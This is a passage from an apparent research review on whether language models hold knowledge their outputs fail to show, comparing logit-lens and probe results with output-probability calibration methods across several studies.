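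Next they gave the model the real questions and applied the logit lens, which converts the state after an intermediate layer into token scores as if it were the final state. For each question and layer, they correlated the resulting ranking with the ranking from the guesses. At most layers, the ranking correlated significantly with the prior on either nearly every question or almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prior is encoded only at certain layers, so it might be possible to separate it from knowledge of the answer.

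That pattern may look sharper than it is because it is based on the number of significant correlations, not their size. In a ranking of 10,000 words, a correlation of 0.02 is significant. A layer could therefore correlate significantly with the prior on every question, but only very weakly. A correlation also doesn't show that a layer pushes the answer towards the prior.

They then tried to get the model to output the correct answers. In one method, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge. In another, they fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights on examples of the task, either throughout the model or in a single layer. They also tried two kinds of steering.

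| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Steered from memory towards the prompt | 9.5% | not reported | 3.9% |
| Word-frequency direction removed | 19.8% | not reported | 6.7% |

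The counting task gave the model a row of identical letters to count. In the acronym task, it had to join the first letters of a list of words, so "clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble" becomes COMPOSE.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the original model already had the information and that fine-tuning mainly stopped the prior from interfering. Their main safeguard was keeping every answer token in the test questions out of the training answers. If 43 is never the answer in training, the model cannot learn to link 43 with a feature of the prompt. When it later counts 43 letters correctly, they infer that the original model must have had a representation of a row of 43 letters.

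This rules out memorized answers, but a model that learned a new procedure during training would pass the same test. Someone who learns to count using rows of 42 and 44 letters can also count a row of 43. The training was also more extensive than "lightweight" suggests. It used between 2,000 and 8,000 examples, each shown 50 times. That is at least 100,000 presentations, which is enough to teach a simple skill.

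Their second argument compares how much fine-tuning helped on different tasks. They fine-tuned the model to multiply three-digit numbers and to write a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to these tasks are all rare, so the prior should do little to favour a wrong answer over the right one. Fine-tuning helped much less here than on counting, ciphers and acronyms. If fine-tuning simply taught the model each task, the gains should have been more similar.

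But fine-tuning could produce unequal gains even if it only taught new skills, because joining first letters is a simple rule, while multiplying 447 by 824 takes many steps. Writing a given number of letters is a closer match for counting, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that fine-tuning did more than teach new skills. Zhang and colleagues accept that it also taught the model something, since it improved both comparison tasks.

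After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy on counting fell steadily as the rows grew longer. The prior's effect was no longer visible, but a model that had just learned to count would show the same pattern.

The original peaks are also weaker evidence of counting than they seem, because a model could produce them without having an exact count for the prior to suppress. Suppose a model estimates a row's length only roughly and rounds to the nearest ten. It will be right on every multiple of ten and wrong on everything else. On rows spread evenly from 1 to 100 letters, it would score 10%, close to Llama 3's 11.5%.

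Fine-tuning a single early layer consistently beat fine-tuning the whole model. On counting, the fully fine-tuned model had overfitted to its training examples. If the model had already computed the correct answer and lost it only in the readout, a change near the output should be enough to fix the error. Changing an early layer is more likely to alter the computation itself, although it could also affect how later layers choose between candidates.

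The extra sentence in the prompt is cleaner evidence because it doesn't train the model or give it information about the question. It raised accuracy on counting by 38 points and on acronyms by 34, so on about a third of all the questions, the original model could give a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. The instruction may still have changed how the model worked, for example by making it number the letters before answering. In that case, the gain would show that the model could work out the answer, but not that it already had the answer and suppressed it.

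Oddly, the sentence made little difference on the cipher, where the prior should be easiest to set aside because the decoded letters are already written out. Perhaps the model cannot avoid this kind of error when asked to, or perhaps most of its wrong answers followed wrongly decoded letters, as GPT-4's did.

The case for a hidden ability is therefore fairly good for acronyms and for cipher answers whose written letters are correct, but it is still open for counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) adds to the doubt about counting, because it cites two studies in which explicit reasoning made models count the letters in words reliably, while larger models and fine-tuning did not.

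### Is the right count in the model's states?

The fall to 0% that Section 1 described for the probes of Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence about Llama 3. Their probe fed the model's output layer, which scores each possible answer separately, and training taught the probe that some answers never occur. It started at the level of random guessing and got worse with training. In effect, the probe learned its own output prior against every answer in the test.

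Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) got much better results with different held-out data in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 correct equally often. The base models scored close to the 33% expected by chance, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1". Probes predicted the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that were not in their training data. This was an easier test than Zhang and colleagues' because the probes' training data included every possible count.

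Datta and colleagues took those readings at the last token of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information was lost between the two positions. They attribute most of the failure to the last layers, where the wrong answer became more probable than the correct one. But they measured this only on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up more probable. Patching gave some independent support by identifying one attention component in Qwen's last layer that lowered the score of the correct count.

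In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave models prompts that repeated a word such as "apple" between 3 and 15 times, and trained a probe to estimate the count. The probe estimates a number on a continuous scale, so it can predict counts that were not in its training data. Venkatesh tested it on each length after training it on all the others. In Llama 3.2 1B, which answered 8 when "apple" appeared ten times, the probe explained over 99% of the variation in the true count at every layer after the first processing step.

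This passes the test that the probes of Zhang and colleagues failed, but there were only 13 prompts and they differed only in length, so anything in the states that grows with prompt length would predict the count just as well. The probe also explained only 84% of the variation at the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which counted ten apples correctly. Over this range of lengths, that means a typical error of about 1.5, so a model that gives the exact answer must be using something more precise than what the probe found.

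### Removing the prior from inside

If the prior only hides a correct answer, removing the prior should reveal that answer without any training. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of steering, both using directions that other researchers had identified. The first direction controls whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt, for instance when a prompt states that the capital of France is London. Pushing the states towards the prompt lowered accuracy on both counting and acronyms. The conflict is different in these tasks, since the model has no remembered fact about how many letters are in the row.

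The second direction reflects how frequent each token is in ordinary text. Removing it nearly halved accuracy on acronyms but raised accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues class this as a failure too, but the rise suggests that token frequency explains some of the counting errors. Token frequency may be the wrong kind of prior for acronyms because the model favours whole words there, and a word can be likely even if its tokens are rare.

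They conclude from these results that the model encodes the prior in too complex a way for linear methods to remove. The evidence supports only the claim that two directions found for other purposes do not capture the prior. They did not report steering with a direction fitted to the prior they had measured from the model's guesses.

Venkatesh removed a component instead of a direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, the wrong answer 8 first ranked highest in one late feed-forward network. When Venkatesh set that network's output to zero, the model never recovered the right count. It still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. According to the logit lens, the highest-ranked number just before the network was 12, whether the list had 8 words or 15, so the network replaced one fixed number with another rather than overwriting a correct count, as Venkatesh describes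 it.

The larger Llama 3.2 3B gave a better result. It normally answered 14 for any list of 10 to 15 repeated words. Venkatesh replaced the output of one late network with its average over lists of different words. The answers for 10, 11, 12 and 15 words then became 11, 11, 13 and 14. Only one is exactly right, but they now follow the length of the list, so the network had been suppressing at least a rough count.

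The frequency of numbers in text also does not easily explain that fixed answer, since 14 is surely rarer than 10. The format of the list mattered more. The 3B model counted ten words correctly when commas separated them. Commas did not help the 1B model, but it correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1. A model's output prior for a particular kind of prompt can be strong and have little to do with what is common in general.

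The prior to remove is therefore the one measured on the same kind of prompt, as in Bhatt and Ivanova's correction for yes/no questions.

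## How much hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities?

A language model gives every candidate answer a probability before a program picks one. If the output prior only adds a constant to each candidate's score, an evaluator can estimate those constants from the probabilities and subtract them, without looking at the model's internal states. Researchers have developed such corrections since 2021, mainly to raise accuracy. They also provide a baseline for claims about latent knowledge, because an answer that an evaluator can recover from the output probabilities was not hidden inside the model.

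### Dividing out the prior

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it whether a new review was positive or negative. With one pair of examples, swapping their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or close to its end, and words that are common in ordinary text. These preferences mostly shifted all its answers towards the same label. For one prompt, requiring a probability of 68% instead of 50% to answer "Positive" would have made the model 94% accurate.

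To estimate the shift without labelled reviews, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the new review. An unbiased model would then give "Positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They divided each answer's probability by its probability for this content-free input:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | examples, question) / P(*y* | examples, "N/A")

With two answers, this correction raises the threshold for choosing "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, so the correction subtracts a constant from the margin. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

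When answers are written in full words, a correct answer in rare words can also lose to a wrong one in common words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short prompt that omits the question, such as "? the answer is:".

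score(*y*) = P(*y* | question) / P(*y* | short prompt)

Suppose option A has a probability of 0.6 with the question and 0.8 without it, while option B has 0.3 and 0.1. The model would normally choose A. Dividing each option's probability with the question by its probability without it gives 0.75 for A and 3 for B, so the corrected choice is B. In terms of Bayes' rule, dividing by the prior leaves the likelihood, so the method picks the answer that the question supports most.

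This discards the prior even when the prior is informative. The results for the largest GPT-3 show both sides:

| Test | Likeliest answer without the question | Likeliest answer with the question | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

Chance is 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the others. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the prior alone beat chance, and removing it lowered accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues note that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd enough for a reader to reject without the question. On OpenBookQA, the answers that seem likely without the question are usually wrong, so any method that penalises them gains some accuracy from the design of the test. A higher score after a correction therefore doesn't prove that the model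 had worked out the extra correct answers.

### Bias towards a letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested Meta's LLaMA 30B on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full exam, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

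Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter combines a prior for the letter with the model's belief in the answer beside it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(answer beside that letter)

They rotate the answers so that each one appears once beside each letter, then average the logarithms:

prior(letter) = softmax[average of log P(letter) over the rotations]

The answers contribute equally to every letter's average and cancel out. Dividing the observed probabilities by the prior then leaves the belief.

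Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 when the right answer is labelled A and 0.6 when it is labelled B. The model picks A both times and is right once. The log-odds for A are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is 1.30, which corresponds to a prior probability of 0.79 for A. Subtracting 1.30 from each leaves +0.90 and −0.90, so the corrected choice is right both times.

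The method needs no correct labels, and an evaluator can estimate the prior on a small share of the questions and reuse it for the rest. It assumes that reordering the options doesn't change the probability the model gives each one once the prior is removed. The bias is mostly toward the letters themselves. With GPT-3.5, removing the letters and asking for the answer in words cut the imbalance between positions from 5.5 points to 1.0, while shuffling the letters barely changed it.

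### Measuring the prior on real questions

A content-free input is sometimes full of content. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, looked at tasks where the model must judge whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the second does seem to follow from the first, so the model leans towards "yes" for a good reason and the correction mistakes this for bias. They replaced the artificial input with the average score over *M* real ones:

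corrected score of *y* = score(*y* | question) − (1/*M*) × sum of score(*y*) over *M* questions

Bhatt and Ivanova's correction works the same way, using a sample in which each answer is correct equally often. They compared it with content-free calibration on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. On yes/no arithmetic, each method raised accuracy by about 12 points. On multiple-choice exams, content-free calibration lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, while their average over real questions changed it by less than one point.

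Subtracting the average margin over unlabelled questions can remove evidence as well as bias. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, a high average margin for "yes" partly reflects evidence about the answers, and subtracting it pushes the model towards "no". The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how often each answer is correct.

### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

These corrections make it possible to test how much of a probe's advantage requires access to internal states. Villuri and colleagues compared a model's answers, its margins and a probe on the same items. They used 600 arguments from an existing collection, which has 30 forms of logical argument, each with 8 to 16 steps and written out for 20 topics. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed by a single edit. Given the premises and one conclusion,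 the model had to answer YES or NO.

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time. It also answered YES to all 503 additional foils, which a program had generated from fixed rules. Yet the margin for YES over NO had an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 argument forms and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each form, so it could not succeed by memorising the forms.

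The margins were all positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. To correct for this offset, Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold, again on 29 forms at a time. The threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The average margin must therefore have been roughly 3.3 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for foils, much like the 4 and 2 in the worked example in Section 1.

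Adjusting the threshold can raise this model's accuracy to about 81% at most. The margins have a *d'* of 1.72, which corresponds to 80.5% accuracy with equal spreads and a neutral threshold. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. This required no labelled answers, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

Content-free calibration reached only 55.9%, and its bias estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The problem Zhou and colleagues found may explain this, because the prompt asks whether one text follows from others.

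Larger models had less to correct:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Restricting it to those two words raised its score from 84.8% to 94.3%. With the new threshold the score was 94.2%, so the threshold contributed nothing at this size, though Villuri and colleagues present the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% as a success for the correction.

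The 0.6B model was already biased before assistant training. Its base version had margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B base model's margins were close to neutral. It is unclear whether assistant training made the small model's bias worse, because the base and assistant-trained versions received different prompt formats.

### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together can narrow down the reason. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

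| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | access to internal states |
| Absence | low | low | nothing that reads the existing states |

The table relies on the fact that each step of the readout, from the final state to the margin and from the margin to its sign, can only lose information. If the margin ranks the items well, the information was lost when the program applied the threshold. If only the probe separates them, it was lost earlier, because the margin doesn't capture the relevant part of the state.

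Real models can fall between the regimes. Qwen3 0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but its readout also did not capture some of the evidence, since *d'* was 1.72 for the margin and 2.28 along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, *d'* was 3.74 for both.

Absence is the hardest regime to establish, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find, and a model that has not yet computed the answer may still do so if it can generate more tokens. When Qwen3 0.6B wrote out its reasoning first, using up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on the logic task rose to 90.2%, which is higher than any threshold on its original margins could have achieved.

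The table also omits reversed margins, such as the one in Section 1, where the 4B model had an AUC of 0.03 after arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO. A fitted threshold gave about 50% accuracy, because the best cut-off on a reversed scale puts every item on the same side. The output probabilities still contained the information, since reversing the sign would raise the AUC to 0.97, but an evaluator needs some labelled items to discover that the sign is wrong. Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to a failure to connect the letters with their assigned meanings.

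### Prompts that move the threshold

The size of the bias depended heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

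This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy must be 50% whenever all the margins have the same sign. The ranking changed little, which is more informative. Across 18 prompts, the AUC of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. For Qwen3 4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points before the correction to 2.2 after it, so most of the model's apparent sensitivity to wording came from the threshold.

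The weakest evidence comes from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face. Across prompts, its AUC varied about as widely (0.60 to 0.82) as its accuracy (50% to 71%). Rewording the question seems to have changed both how well the model ranked the conclusions and where its threshold fell.

A threshold fitted on one phrasing worked only partly on another. Accuracy was 77–83% when the two phrasings produced similar biases, and 63–75% when their biases differed by two standard deviations.

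Worked examples in the prompt can do much the same job as a fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins of Qwen3 0.6B on 1,120 items with and without four examples:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

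The examples moved the threshold almost exactly to the middle but hardly improved the ranking. They did change the order of the margins, since the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.79 and adding a constant would have left it at 1. These changes largely cancelled out, so nearly all the gain in accuracy came from moving the threshold.

Better performance after a few examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the task from them. Examples can also move a model away from the right answer, as the swapped film reviews showed. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes an extreme case caused by the examples' labels. Pythia 1B, a small open model, scored 0% after 16 examples with these labels and 65% after 16 control examples. Placing one corrective example last in a set of eight raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it first had no effect. Content-free calibration fixed the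 errors in an arithmetic task but left a gap of 40 points in a category task, more than a simple bias towards a label would explain.

### How much of the signal is logic?

A probe that separates valid conclusions from foils may be responding to how plausible the conclusions sound. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises, which makes it impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817 without premises, and to 0.828 with premises borrowed from another argument. Most of the probe's success therefore did not depend on the right premises.

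The type of foil made a large difference. When the foil was a negated conclusion, the probe reached an AUC of 0.933 without any premises, presumably because a negated sentence often sounds odd. When the foil used the same words but swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That increase is much better evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises. But 527 of the 600 foils in the main test reversed a statement's polarity, and only a small minority were swaps.

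Villuri and colleagues report this control for the probe but not for the margin. The margin's score of 0.887, and the 81% accuracy it makes possible, may therefore partly reflect plausibility. The correction shows that the model's outputs could separate the two sets of sentences, but not that the model had judged the arguments.

The maze task, in which an ant moves around a grid, removes this problem. Each item states a final position, and every false position is the true end of some other path, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the item is true. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES to every item. On paths of four to six moves, there was almost nothing to find (see Section 1). On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

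The margin captured a smaller share of the probe's separation on the short paths than on the logic task, although Villuri and colleagues treat the short paths as a smaller version of the logic result. If the scores follow normal distributions, these AUCs correspond to a *d'* of 0.31 for the margin and 0.76 for the probe, so the margin captured about 40% of the separation that the probe found, compared with 75% on the logic task. Most of what the probe found in the small model was therefore missing from its output probabilities in the cleaner of the two tasks. A larger model with 1.7 billion parameters fits Villuri and colleagues' account better. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy on the maze task from 52.5% to 70.9%.

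### What a probe adds

On the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. The two smaller differences are barely distinguishable from zero. The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled arguments and the margin involved no training. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from fitting this particular test.

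The probe got only 22 more of the 1,200 items right than the 4B model did. The model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them. But the probe made 60 errors overall (95.0% accuracy), so it must also have been wrong on 30 items that the model got right.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their evidence supports this for the logic task, but it comes from artificial problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Other researchers report larger gaps on factual questions. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not alter the internal states that the probe reads, so they cannot say whether the model uses those states to produce the margin.

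A different account locates the problem inside the model. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The two used increasingly different directions in later layers, and the directions differed most on tests where the first probe beat the model by a wide margin. Those gaps were far from uniform:

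| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain from the probe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, questions about age stereotypes | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 85.0% | +0.2 |

An output prior could account for part of the largest gap. "Undetermined" is the correct option for about half of the BBQ questions, which lack the information needed for an answer. Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time on the two BBQ tests, while the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. A constant bias against "undetermined" would produce this difference, and a probe trained on the same kind of question would learn to correct for it. Park and colleagues compare the probe with the model's answers. Comparing it with answers from probabilities corrected for this bias would show how much of the gap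 remains.

### Answers in the model's own words

Most claims about hidden knowledge come from a different design, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this design, with models that wrote the conclusions themselves. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness.

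The visible features did at least as well as the probes. When a keyword match decided which answers were correct, the features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new arguments and the probes reached 0.856. When two leading language models judged the answers more carefully, under a strict standard, the features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe reached 0.818. Combining the features with the probe gave no improvement. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could tell from the text which answers were bad.

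Some of the probe's apparent success also came from the keyword labels. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and format. The internal states contain information about both, so a probe can predict the label without any information about correctness. Under the more careful labels, the share of strictly correct answers dropped from 15.7% to 5.5%. Even before the model had started its answer, a classifier using measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe.

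These results leave open whether the internal states contain more than the text does. A model that writes complete, fluent answers would leave fewer visible clues, and a probe might then have an advantage. But a researcher who reports only the probe's score can't tell whether it has that advantage. A question with a one-word answer avoids the problem, because a wrong YES and a right YES are the same text.

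### When the probabilities are not available

All of these corrections need more than the text of the answer, and companies increasingly withhold the probabilities. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message with the same restriction for the GPT-5 series. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but the newer models did not.

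An evaluator can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 samples per question from GPT-3.5. This works less well when the bias is large. For Qwen3 0.6B, margins of 3.3 and 2.5 correspond to "YES" on about 96% and 92% of samples at a temperature of 1. With 100 samples, chance moves each figure by two or three percentage points, so the counts would preserve some of the ranking. If both margins were higher by 7, the model would say "NO" less than once in 10,000 samples, and the counts would almost certainly not show the difference.

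In a reasoning model, the written reasoning usually determines the final word before the model produces it, so the probability of that word mostly reflects the reasoning that came before. To estimate how likely the model is to give a particular answer overall, an evaluator would have to sample the whole chain of reasoning repeatedly.

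## When does a probe show knowledge that the outputs do not?

The gap between probes and outputs is largest on factual questions, where the model has to recall a name that is not in the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict which answers were right. The probes worked best at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that position reached an AUC of 0.85 for the post-trained Mistral 7B, while the best score computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

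These AUCs compare answers to different questions, so a probe can do well by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this using internal states from early in a model's written reasoning. Across questions, these states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely beat the output probabilities on another.

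Their better evidence for hidden knowledge comes from sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to choose one. On some groups of trivia questions, including those that Mistral usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure of knowledge. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

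*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

This is essentially an AUC for a single question. Random scores give a *K* of about 0.5, and a *K* of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The scores can come from the model's outputs or its internal states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities.

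Gekhman and colleagues tested three output scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second adjusts this for length, since longer answers tend to be less probable. For the third, called P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of "correct". Here are two of these scores and the probe's score for Gemma 2 9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" (The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.)

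| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

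The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject even the correct answers. This doesn't affect *K*, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The full test had about 1,700 questions asking whom a person married, who wrote a work, which company makes a product, or which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess. The post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each gave its most likely answer to every question, followed by 1,000 sampled answers. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the one in the dataset. When a model had not produced the dataset's answer, as on 64% of questions, the researchers added it to the model's answers.

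The probe was a linear classifier trained on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues left out questions the model couldn't answer because they worried that the probe would learn to recognise those questions rather than to tell right answers from wrong ones.

For every model and every type of question, P(True) was the best output score, and the probe had a higher average *K*. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, from 0.50 to 0.70), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These models can therefore often recognise an answer that they are unlikely to write.

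### Answers the models never gave

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the dataset's answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give that answer a probability below 1%.

Luck is a poor explanation for this, because a random ranking would seldom put the right answer first. Based on the published counts, the marriage questions had more than 200 different candidate answers each, on average. A probe that had only learned how probable each answer was would have ranked these correct answers near the bottom. Still, 9% of all questions is only about a sixth of those on which every sampled answer was wrong. On most of the rest, the probe also failed to put the right answer first.

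The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. On average, the models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, but this requires already knowing the correct answers. The published comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest of the output scores.

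### Better informed or better calibrated?

An earlier experiment suggests a more ordinary reason why a probe can outperform a model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older base models on three tests: yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions, here with two options each (SciQ), and factual claims to mark true or false (CREAK).

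| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, model's answer | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-J, answer and probe combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's output by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They use the word "deception" only because earlier authors did, and do not claim that the models intend to deceive. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output are each more accurate on different questions, which is why combining them sometimes helps.

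On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model's output rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. When the evidence was weak, the model often gave one answer a high probability, while the probe stayed near even odds and was right slightly more often. This advantage does not suggest that the model strongly favoured the right answer internally and then output another.

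Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and on that dataset the accuracy of the models' answers was close to chance. A strong bias towards answering "true" or "false" could explain both the deception cases and the low accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words without correcting for such a bias, and did not report how well the models' scores ranked the claims. They also suspect that a better prompt would change the CREAK results substantially. A similar bias may explain the BoolQ results, where both models scored exactly 61.8%, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question.

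### What the controls rule out

Several other explanations can account for a successful probe, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Did Gekhman and colleagues report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A second probe trained on random labels | The probe memorised its training examples | no |
| New questions and new answers in the test | The probe learned particular questions or answers | new questions, but some answers could recur |
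| A classifier that sees only the text | The wording gives the answer away | no |
| The model's output probabilities | The information had already reached the output | yes, three scores |
| An intervention on the internal states | The model does not use the information | no |

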